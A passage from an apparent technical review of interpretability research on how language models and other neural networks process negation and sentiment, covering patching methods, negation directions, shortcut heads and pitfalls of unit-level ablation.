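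Singh and colleagues suggest that some units respond only to Arabic anger because Arabic expressions of anger often contain intensifiers and idioms that European languages lack. They didn't test this, but a simple check would be to compare the units' activations on angry Arabic sentences with and without the intensifiers.

### One neuron, a set of neurons and a direction

A single unit can be enough to read sentiment: the 2017 sentiment unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy. The largest changes to a model's sentiment predictions come from intervening on directions. Intervening on the DAS direction flipped 53.5% of treebank predictions, while changing sets of neurons in RoBERTa altered 32.4% of predicted emotions. These figures come from different models, labels and interventions, so we can't use them to measure how much better a direction is than a set of neurons.

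A single direction doesn't capture all the sentiment information either. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues patched a circuit of nine attention heads at the adjective and verb of the toy reviews. Swapping only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of predictions, compared with 97% when they swapped all directions.

The geometry of the residual stream suggests why a set of neurons could steer sentiment better than one. An MLP neuron with activation $a$ and fixed output vector $w$ adds $a \cdot w$ to the stream, which changes the activation along the sentiment direction $\theta$ by $a\,(\theta \cdot w)$. In GPT-2 small, a few neurons have output vectors that align with $\theta$ much more closely than the other neurons' vectors do.

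Suppose that such a neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $\theta$. Most of its effect is then in other directions, where it may change things unrelated to sentiment. If we change $k$ equally strong neurons of this kind, and their other effects are perpendicular to each other, the combined change has a cosine similarity with $\theta$ of

$$\frac{0.3\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{0.09k + 0.91}}$$

This is 0.71 for 10 neurons and 0.95 for 100. Real neurons' side effects overlap, so the true values would probably be lower. The calculation also assumes that researchers choose neurons by their fixed vectors. Neurons chosen only because they are active on happy sentences might not steer the model towards happiness, because a neuron's activation doesn't determine the direction of $w$.

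## Neurons and attention heads that handle "not" in current language models

Two papers trace how attention heads and MLP neurons in transformers process "not", though neither is about sentiment. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses unfinished statements such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

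"Not" may take the same route through the network in sentiment tasks, since attention has to bring information about it to the MLP neurons in a film review just as in a question about Spain. Its effect on the answer may differ, however. "Not good" moves an opinion along a scale by an amount that depends on the adjective, whereas "not the capital of Spain" rules out one city and leaves thousands of acceptable answers. Neither paper tests intensifiers or compares its negation signals with the sentiment direction.

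### How often models repeat the answer

Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing datasets of factual questions, logical puzzles and questions about images. In each pair, one prompt contains "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and the other doesn't. They counted how often a model changed its answer when the prompt was negated, using only questions it had answered correctly without the negator. They also checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals.

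| Model | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Even the best model repeated its original answer 37.4% of the time. Llama and OLMo can't process images, so their results cover only four of the datasets.

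These rates partly reflect how odd the questions are. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might respond as if the "not" were a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but did not check whether they sounded natural or report how people answer them.

When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they were more confident in it. They also tended to give one answer more than others to negated questions, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will usually be right for Spain and wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they gave most often under negation.

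### Activation patching and attribution patching

To find the components responsible, Yoon and colleagues compared each model's activations on the two prompts of a pair. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into the other, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how the output changes. They measured the output with the gap

$$g = \log P(\text{alternative}) - \log P(\text{original answer})$$

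which is positive when the model prefers "Paris" to "Madrid".

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but needs a separate run for each component and prompt. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues searched 353,280 neurons. They therefore ranked them with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score for neuron $j$ is

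$$S_j = \big(m_j^{\text{neg}} - m_j^{\text{orig}}\big)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_j}$$

where $m_j$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and the slope comes from the negated prompt. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 0.5 without "not" and 2.0 with it, and that the slope is 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so restoring the activation to 0.5 should reduce the preference for "Paris" by about 0.3.

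Unlike conductance, attribution patching uses the slope at one end only, so its estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant from 2.0 to 0.5. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with measured effects for the connections in a small model. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching can miss an important component when attention is saturated, which makes the slope a poor guide, or when positive and negative effects cancel.

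The errors can also be large in current models. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at the five components with the largest measured effects on each task. On factual prompts, the average error was 53% of the range of measured effects in Llama-3.1-8B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for neuron activations taken after the nonlinear function, where Yoon and colleagues took theirs. Zhang and Wang attribute the small reduction to the output being nearly linear in those activations, but a small correction doesn't prove that the original error was small.

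Averaging over many prompts, as Yoon and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily remove the errors in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that an attention head's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. The ranking of neurons is therefore a shortlist that needs testing with real interventions.

### A shared negation direction

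Yoon and colleagues used activation patching to trace the effect of "not" through Gemma 3-12B. They replaced the information that attention carries from one group of words to another, and measured how far the gap moved back towards its value on the original prompt. For example, if the gap is −5 on the original prompt and 3 on the negated one, reducing it from 3 to 1 moves it 2/8, or 25%, of the way back.

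Blocking the direct path from "not" to the last token moved the gap by only 1.3%, so little information took that path. The larger effects came in two steps. In layers 8 to 11, attention carried information from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of" (an effect of 15.1%). In layers 22 to 25, it carried information from those words to the last token (21.9%). Other words had an equally large effect in the second step, so there may be several routes.

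The word "not" changed the residual stream at the last token in much the same direction regardless of the question. At layer 22, the change for an individual prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean change. Similarly, "not" pushed the hidden state of the GRU trained on Yelp reviews in a consistent direction. In the language model, though, the effect reaches the last token only after attention has passed it through other words.

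To test whether the direction matters, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean change from the residual stream at the last token of negated prompts. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. They used only prompts on which the model had given a suitable alternative, so each restored answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The result is much weaker outside the Gemma family. The table shows how often the answer matched the original before and after the mean change was subtracted once, at a fixed layer.

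| Model | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama, because the effect on the gap peaked at layer 13 in that model. But when a later test repeated the subtraction at layer 14 for every generated token, only 21.3% of Llama's answers matched the original. A single direction seems to account for much of the effect of "not" in Gemma 3, but this evidence doesn't show the same for the other two models.

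Part of the direction may also reflect the extra word in most negated prompts rather than negation. Comparing negated prompts with a question such as "What is now the capital of Spain?" would show how much of the change is specific to "not".

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon and colleagues use this question to illustrate a three-part mechanism. The supporting measurements are mostly averages over many questions in Gemma 3-12B.

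First, the model retrieves less information from "Spain". Some attention heads at the last token normally attend strongly to "Spain" and promote "Madrid", but they attend to it less when the prompt contains "not". When negation succeeded, the attention of head 13 in layer 31 to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. This head has little effect on its own, since restoring the information it normally takes from those words raised the log-probability of the original answer by only 0.129, making that answer about 14% more likely.

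Second, other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote cities in general, though this claim has the weakest support. Yoon and colleagues examined the heads with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's output matrix to see which words it promotes. Head 8 in layer 25 promoted answers of the right kind, but slightly less with negation than without it. Removing this head made the original answer more likely and the alternative less likely. We'd expect this if the head suppressed "Madrid" rather than supporting every city equally.

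Third, MLP neurons promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". They tend to favour similar candidates even when the original answer is different, which could explain the negation bias. Saying that they promote the alternative is only partly accurate, because its log-probability fell by 1.06 when Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 of these neurons. The model's preference for "Paris" over "Madrid" still grew, because the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26.

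### Restoring the selected neurons

The top 1% of neurons (3,533) account for 39.7% of the total positive attribution score, and the top 10% account for 75.5%. These shares are based on estimated effects and exclude neurons with negative scores, so they don't measure how much of the model's handling of negation depends on these neurons. As with the 2015 heatmaps, repeating the calculation for a neutral word would show how much of this concentration is due to "not".

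The intervention used a much smaller set, the top 256 neurons. Yoon and colleagues ran the negated prompt from each of 1,540 pairs not used to select these neurons, but fixed the neurons at their values from the original prompt. They did the same for the five attention heads whose attention changed most. They compared each set with randomly chosen components, using the same number in each layer.

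| Components restored | Gap moved back | Random components | Original answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% | 37.4% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% | 43.6% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% | 56.3% |

This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answer, but random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, like the random directions in the GRU. Neurons with equally large changes but low attribution scores would provide a harder test.

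The combined effect, 35.2%, is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 46.1%, possibly because the heads influence the answer partly through the neurons. Restoring the heads would then also undo some of the neurons' changes.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the negation direction acts through these neurons and heads. On 612 factual prompts, removing the direction restored the original answer 56.6% of the time. When they then set the selected heads and neurons to their values under normal negation, the rate fell to 17.4%, so much of the direction's effect must pass through these components.

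The neurons aren't a general negation module, though. Yoon and colleagues also selected the top 256 separately for each type of question, such as questions about capitals or occupations. On average, only 21.5% of each set, or about 55 neurons, were in the overall top 256.

### Moving "not" to the negated concept

Zhou and colleagues studied simpler prompts in more depth, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates. Their non-negated prompts contain "indeed" where the negated ones contain "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". This controls for the extra word better than just omitting "not".

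In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the last token of the negated concept, here "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual stream at that token to detect whether the prompt was negated, and it was almost perfectly accurate by layer 4. At this stage, the vector for "not amphibian" looks roughly like the vector for "amphibian" plus a fixed vector for "not".

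A fixed addition can't turn both "amphibian" into "mammal" and "gas" into "solid", so the model has to combine the two pieces of information somewhere. To find where, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the last token of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Their method, attention sink ablation, lets the token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they disabled attention around layer 14 of Llama, and there was a similar drop in the middle layers of Mistral. Replacing the outputs of these layers with those from the "indeed" prompt gave consistent results.

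The logit lens suggests which words the attention outputs of the middle layers promote or suppress. For "not gas", they promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", they promoted "America". According to a language model used as an annotator, at least one promoted word was related to the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts, and suppressed words were related to the original concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", for more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model mainly constructs a representation of "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, suppresses "gas".

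The 80% and 30% figures count how often a related word appears, not how much each process contributes to the answer. For each prompt, the annotator saw the top ten words from each of nine layers, which gave 90 chances to find a related word. A fairer comparison would remove the promoting and suppressing parts of the attention output separately and measure how much accuracy falls in each case.

After the middle layers, MLPs turn the constructed representation into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues identified important MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 of Llama and used sparse autoencoders to split their outputs into features. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For substances that are not gases, another promoted "metal" and "silver". They checked 50 features by hand for each of about 20 prompts and found clear ones like these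 for only eight prompts. These are sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons, so we can't infer from them how many neurons are involved.

### Late attention heads that promote the wrong answer

Despite this machinery, the models handled "not" badly. With "indeed", they preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one at least 91.8% of the time. With "not", their accuracy was between 45.2% and 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They produced completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

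Zhou and colleagues attribute many of these errors to shortcut heads, which are attention heads in later layers that promote words associated with the concept regardless of the "not". To test this, they disabled all attention from a chosen layer onward. The table gives percentage accuracy on negated prompts, with the starting layer that worked best for each model.

| Model | Normal | Late attention disabled | First disabled layer |
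|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The gains range from 7.8 to 20.7 percentage points. They are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. Still, every model improved, whereas removing part of a network usually makes it worse. Accuracy on the "indeed" prompts was already close to its normal level when attention stopped at these layers.

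Reading the answer directly from an intermediate layer, which skips both the later MLPs and the later attention, helped less, raising accuracy by 1.8 to 16.4 points. This fits the finding that later MLPs help produce the right answer while some later attention heads hinder it.

Shortcut heads can't explain all the errors, because the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong with late attention disabled. The intervention switches off every head in the later layers, so it also doesn't show how many of them are shortcut heads.

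### Construction or suppression

The two papers largely agree on how information about "not" moves through the model. Attention first moves it to nearby words, middle layers pass it to the last token, and later MLPs help turn it into an answer. The papers also identify similar layers in versions of the same model. Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the negation direction had its largest effect at layer 13 of Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhou and colleagues found the critical attention around layer 14.

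The two groups disagree about what happens next. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the model constructs a new concept, while Yoon and colleagues describe it retrieving the original answer more weakly and being pushed towards a usual alternative. The prompts may explain much of this difference. "Not gas" has natural counterparts in "solid" and "liquid", whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves only a long list of other cities. A model can form a useful representation of the first phrase before it retrieves any answer, but for the second it may have little to work with except "Madrid" and its usual alternatives. Running both sets of methods on both kinds of prompt would test this.

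Sentiment seems closer to "not gas", because "good" has an obvious opposite. But if construction always produced the opposite, "not good" would become "bad", which is stronger than most people mean.

The accounts of failure also overlap. Yoon and colleagues say that the model's correction is too weak, and Zhou and colleagues say that a separate mechanism overrides it. A late head that still attends to "Spain" despite the "not" would fit either description. The size of the intervention also matters. Yoon and colleagues changed a handful of heads, while Zhou and colleagues disabled all attention in up to half of the layers.

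### What neuron activations alone would miss

Yoon and colleagues separated the two ways in which attention can change and found that the effect of the answer words came mainly from how strongly the last token attended to them, rather than from the information stored there. Researchers who had only a table of neuron activations for the original and negated prompts might therefore see little of importance at "Spain".

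If a simplified attention head attends to "Spain" with weight $\alpha$ and reads the vector $v$ from it, the word contributes $\alpha v$ to the head's output. When $\alpha$ falls from 0.363 to 0.086, that contribution shrinks by 76%, even if $v$ and every neuron activation at "Spain" stay the same.

Neurons at the last token would change as a result, and a paired-sentence contrast could find them. But it couldn't distinguish a neuron that responds to weaker retrieval of "Madrid" from one that responds to a "not" signal arriving by another route, because both would have different activations on the two prompts. To tell them apart, researchers also need to record attention weights and head outputs, then patch them separately.

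As in the GRU, the result depends on where researchers record activations. At "amphibian" in the early layers, the two-by-two design would show a negation effect but little interaction between "not" and the concept. The interaction would appear only in later layers, at another token.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, including head 11 in layer 5, strongly affects the model's sensitivity to negation. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive on the main test set but more sensitive on a second one, xNot360. A head's contribution to negation may depend on the kind of text, much as the meaning of a neuron's top examples does.

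### Registering "not" and still answering wrongly

Zhou and colleagues separate sensitivity from accuracy. A model is sensitive to a pair of prompts if "not" moves its preference towards the right answer by any amount, but it is accurate only if the right answer ends up ahead. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 4 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model is sensitive but still answers "frog", which is wrong. All six models were sensitive on at least 95.1% of pairs, although their accuracy was close to chance.

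Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3-12B. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, attention from head 13 in layer 31 to words such as "Spain" still fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. The fall was smaller than in the successful cases, but it shows that "not" affected the head.

They then strengthened the model's own response to "not" on 606 prompts where it had repeated the original answer. Removing what five heads read from the answer words left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the effect of "not" on the 256 neurons left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%. With random components, about 98.5% stayed the same. Strengthening the signal can change many wrong answers, but these figures count any departure from the original answer, including answers that may make no sense.

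It's less clear why the signal is too weak. Yoon and colleagues suggest that confident answers have more support for the signal to overcome. If the selected heads supplied that extra support, they should contribute more to the original answer in the failed cases. Their average contribution was 0.047 in failures and 0.084 in successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence and repetition are linked in their data, but these heads don't explain the link.

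Training that amplifies the model's own response to "not" helps. Yoon and colleagues took the change that "not" causes in the model's output scores, extended it until another answer won by a clear margin, and trained Gemma 3-12B to match the result. The margin was larger when the model had been more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the factual dataset used for training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five other datasets. At least 97% of the new answers were still of the right kind. But when the model also favoured the original answer under negation, the rate rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%. In those cases, part of the model's response to "not" favours the answer that negation rules out.

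## What a unit's activation pattern cannot show about the computation

A unit's activation can differ reliably between "good" and "not good", even after every statistical control, and still reveal little about how the model computes negation. Researchers may be measuring activations along arbitrary axes. Other units may hold copies of the same signal. The unit may respond to something else in other kinds of text. Even an intervention can mislead if it puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

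### Rotating the axes

Suppose that a layer has two units. One holds the adjective's sentiment $s$, which is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The other holds $n$, which is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. Now replace them with

$$u_1 = \frac{s+n}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s-n}{\sqrt2}$$

This change of axes is a rotation combined with a reflection. If $h$ is the old state and $R$ is the matrix of the transformation, the new state is $Rh$. If we replace the next layer's weights $W$ with $WR^\top$, it computes $WR^\top Rh = Wh$, as before, so every output of the network stays the same.

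| Phrase | $s$ | $n$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| bad | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Before the rotation, one unit responds only to the adjective and the other only to "not". Afterwards, both units respond to both words, with negation effects of 0.71 and −0.71. Someone comparing heatmaps would call the original network localist and the rotated one distributed, although both compute the same function.

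Ablating single units has the same problem. Setting $n$ to zero turns "not good" into exactly "good". Setting $u_2$ to zero distorts the encoding of every phrase in the table except "not good". For "good", the next layer then recovers a sentiment of 0.5 and a negation signal of 0.5, though the phrase contains no "not".

The best objection to the rotation argument is that it fails where a network applies a function to each unit separately, as most networks do. For example, a ReLU on the original axes maps "bad" to (0, 0) and "not bad" to (0, 1). On the rotated axes, it maps both to (0, 0), so no later weights can recover the difference.

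The unit axes therefore matter for MLP neurons, for convolutional filters followed by a ReLU, for tanh units, and for LSTM and GRU units, whose gates multiply each unit separately. In theory, they don't matter for word vectors or for the residual stream of a transformer, because the layers that take these vectors as input begin with a matrix multiplication. The 768 emotion units that Singh and colleagues studied in XLM-R are in the residual stream, so this reply doesn't apply to them.

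Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compared removing single units with removing random directions in image classifiers. They removed the units of a layer one at a time and recorded the damage to the worst-hit class. They then rotated the layer at random, removed one direction at a time, and rotated back. Removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. The small neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama also suggest that MLP neurons are useful axes.

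The theory doesn't quite hold for the residual stream either. In trained transformers, some of its coordinates stand out even though the architecture gives them no special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the method most developers use to adjust a network's weights. In Anthropic's summary of the work, they confidently rule out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

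Adam could have this effect because it rescales the update for each weight separately. The forum post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and undoes the rotation. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Adam's first step is about equally large for every weight, so if the gradient is (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). On the rotated axes above, the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41) and the step is again (1, 1), but on the original axes that step is (1.41, 0).

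However, a coordinate that stands out does not necessarily have a simple meaning. Although the GRU trained on Yelp reviews has gates on every unit, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo described its response to "not" with directions that combine units.

### Copies of the same signal

Suppose two units are both 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise, and the output is $\max(u_1, u_2)$. Setting either unit alone to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the 1. Setting both to zero removes the negation signal. The table compares this rule with three others. Under all four rules, the output after "not" is 1 before ablation, and the table shows how much ablation changes it.

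| Output | $u_1$ removed | $u_2$ removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(u_1, u_2)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $(u_1 + u_2)/2$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| $\min(u_1, u_2)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $u_1$ alone | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Activations can't distinguish these four networks, because the two units have the same activations in all of them. Ablating one unit at a time distinguishes them only if we don't take the zeros in the first row to mean that the units do nothing. Ablating both together shows that they do contribute. When the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with the maximum, each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. When it is smaller, as with the minimum, the network needs both units, and adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

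It is hard to find the right units to remove together, since a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs. Zhou and Sun's group used a greedy search, which removes the unit whose loss most reduces accuracy on a chosen class, then repeats this with the remaining units. In one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, removing the top five units for a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect. But a greedy search can miss perfect copies, since removing either copy alone has no effect. Researchers could find those by grouping units with highly correlated activations and removing each group as a whole.

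Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage a network to keep copies of its information. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out that these copies can help a network tolerate dropout. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10% to 30%. Networks that had memorised random labels lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate, then lost it much faster than networks trained on the true labels. This is what we'd expect if the memorising networks held just enough copies to tolerate the dropout used in training.

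Zhou and colleagues found that adding dropout to one layer of AlexNet greatly reduced the worst damage from removing any single unit in that layer, while overall accuracy fell by only 2%. A unit's apparent importance therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

If ablating a supposed negation unit doesn't have the predicted effect, researchers can explain away the result by claiming that other units redundantly carry the same information. To keep the negation claim testable, they have to name those units and predict what removing them together will do.

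### Units with several meanings

A unit might have activation $\max(2n, 3q)$, where $n$ is 1 if the sentence contains a negator and $q$ is 1 if it reports a sports result. Its top sentences would nearly all contain negators in film reviews and would all report results in sports news. Someone who saw only one set of examples would find one clear meaning and miss the other.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT suggested song titles in one corpus but not in another. "Neuron" here means one entry of the final vector for the whole sentence, not an MLP neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* found the same inconsistency between corpora in weighted combinations of units. Random directions showed apparent patterns much as single units did, so a theme among a unit's top sentences isn't evidence that the unit has a special role.

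The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the narrow range of sentences in any one corpus. Possibly, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to form a cluster. Another corpus has different clusters, so a different cluster would be furthest along the same direction.

A reader can miss a unit's rarer meaning even within one corpus. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in GPT-2 small with almost 50 examples of its main behaviour for every example of a second behaviour. Someone who read 20 of these examples at random would have about a two in three chance of missing the second behaviour. Foote's method multiplies each entry of the neuron's input by the corresponding weight and then clusters the results. Examples that activate the neuron for different reasons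 tend to end up in different clusters, which separates the rare behaviour from the main one.

According to Foote, the favoured explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units. For example, two units can represent three properties if each property has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others.

| Property | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
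| Negation | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later ReLU unit can detect negation by taking $u_1$ as its input. It outputs 1 for negation and 0 for the other two properties, because the ReLU removes the −0.5. If a sentence contains both negation and legal language, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the later unit outputs 0.5, so the signal is weaker but still present. The arrangement works well as long as few of the properties occur together.

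In the rotation example, rotating the axes back gives each property its own unit, but no rotation can do that here because there are three properties and only two units.

A paired-sentence contrast would correctly show that $u_1$ responds to negation. But setting $u_1$ to zero also lowers the legal-language signal from 1 to 0.75, so "negation unit" is an incomplete description. Researchers who study only film reviews can reasonably set this aside, since legal language and code hardly ever appear there, but they must then limit their claim to film reviews. Anyone who edits the unit in a general-purpose model should expect side effects on other kinds of text.

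### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers ablate a unit by replacing its activation with another number, and the choice of number can decide the result. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 in "also good" and 6 in "not good", and the next layer subtracts 4 to get a negation signal. The normal signal is then 0 for "also good" and 2 for "not good".

| Replacement | Signal in "not good" | Signal in "also good" |
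|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | −4 | −4 |
| Mean, if half the sentences are negated | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random sentence | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Value from the matched sentence | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing the unit sends the later layers a signal of −4, which they have never received. If the output changes, the cause may be this unfamiliar value rather than the loss of information about "not". Zeroing also disrupts sentences without a negator, so the unit would look important for everything.

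Mean ablation keeps the unit's usual level and removes only what varies between sentences. But this unit is always at 4 or 6, so its mean of 5 is also a value it never takes. The mean also depends on the data. If only 5% of sentences contained a negator, the mean would be 4.1, and mean ablation would barely change the unit's activation on the other 95%.

Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value from a random sentence, so the value is always realistic. Researchers have to average over many draws, since some will happen to match the original value. The combination of values across units can still be unrealistic, since this unit may be at its "not" value while the others reflect a sentence with no negator. Taking the value from the matched sentence, as in activation patching, reduces this problem and directly measures what "not" contributes through the unit.

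Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. As they removed more filters, zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation. A likely reason is that zero is a common value after a ReLU and indicates that the filter found no match, while the mean adds weak evidence for a match to every image. Zero has no such meaning for an LSTM cell or a residual stream coordinate, so none of these methods is a safe default.

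Interventions on directions have a related weakness, because they can change the output through a unit that does not respond to "not". Suppose that $u_1$ is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise but has no effect on the output, while $u_2$ is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Neither unit passes information about "not" to the output. Now take the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and replace its value in a negated sentence with its value in a sentence without "not". The state goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the output changes because $u_2$ now has a value it never normally takes. A search for the direction with the largest effect might select this one.

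Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that methods such as distributed alignment search, which gave the largest effects in Tigges and colleagues' sentiment tests, could produce illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Whichever side is right about the definition, researchers still need to check whether the units' values after an intervention also occur on ordinary text.

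### Selectivity and importance

Many researchers assumed that the units most selective for a class would also be the most important for recognising it. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity against importance in three image classifiers. They gave each unit the score

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over the other classes. Averages of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

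The rank correlation between selectivity and this damage was only 0.095 in the network for handwritten digits. In the network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of 0.19 between activation and ablation in a sentiment classifier.

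However, an average over all classes can hide large effects. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Even a fall of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the class it affected most, although selectivity still predicted the overall drop poorly.

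Accuracy gains for some classes can also offset losses for others. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, affected classes unevenly and improved accuracy for some.

Researchers who remove a possible negation unit should report accuracy on negated sentences separately. If 5% of sentences contain a negator and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

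Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to relying on ablation at all, because it removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. They penalized selectivity during training instead. In one network, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy changed by only about 2%. When they trained networks to be more selective, the networks performed worse.

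The penalty might only have rotated selectivity out of individual units and into combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. The networks had evidently learned a different solution, at least in the earlier layers.

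This shows that a network can work without highly selective units, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. The experiments also tested selectivity only for the classes that the network outputs. Negation is an intermediate feature in sentiment classification, and Morcos and colleagues said explicitly that they hadn't tested selectivity for such features.

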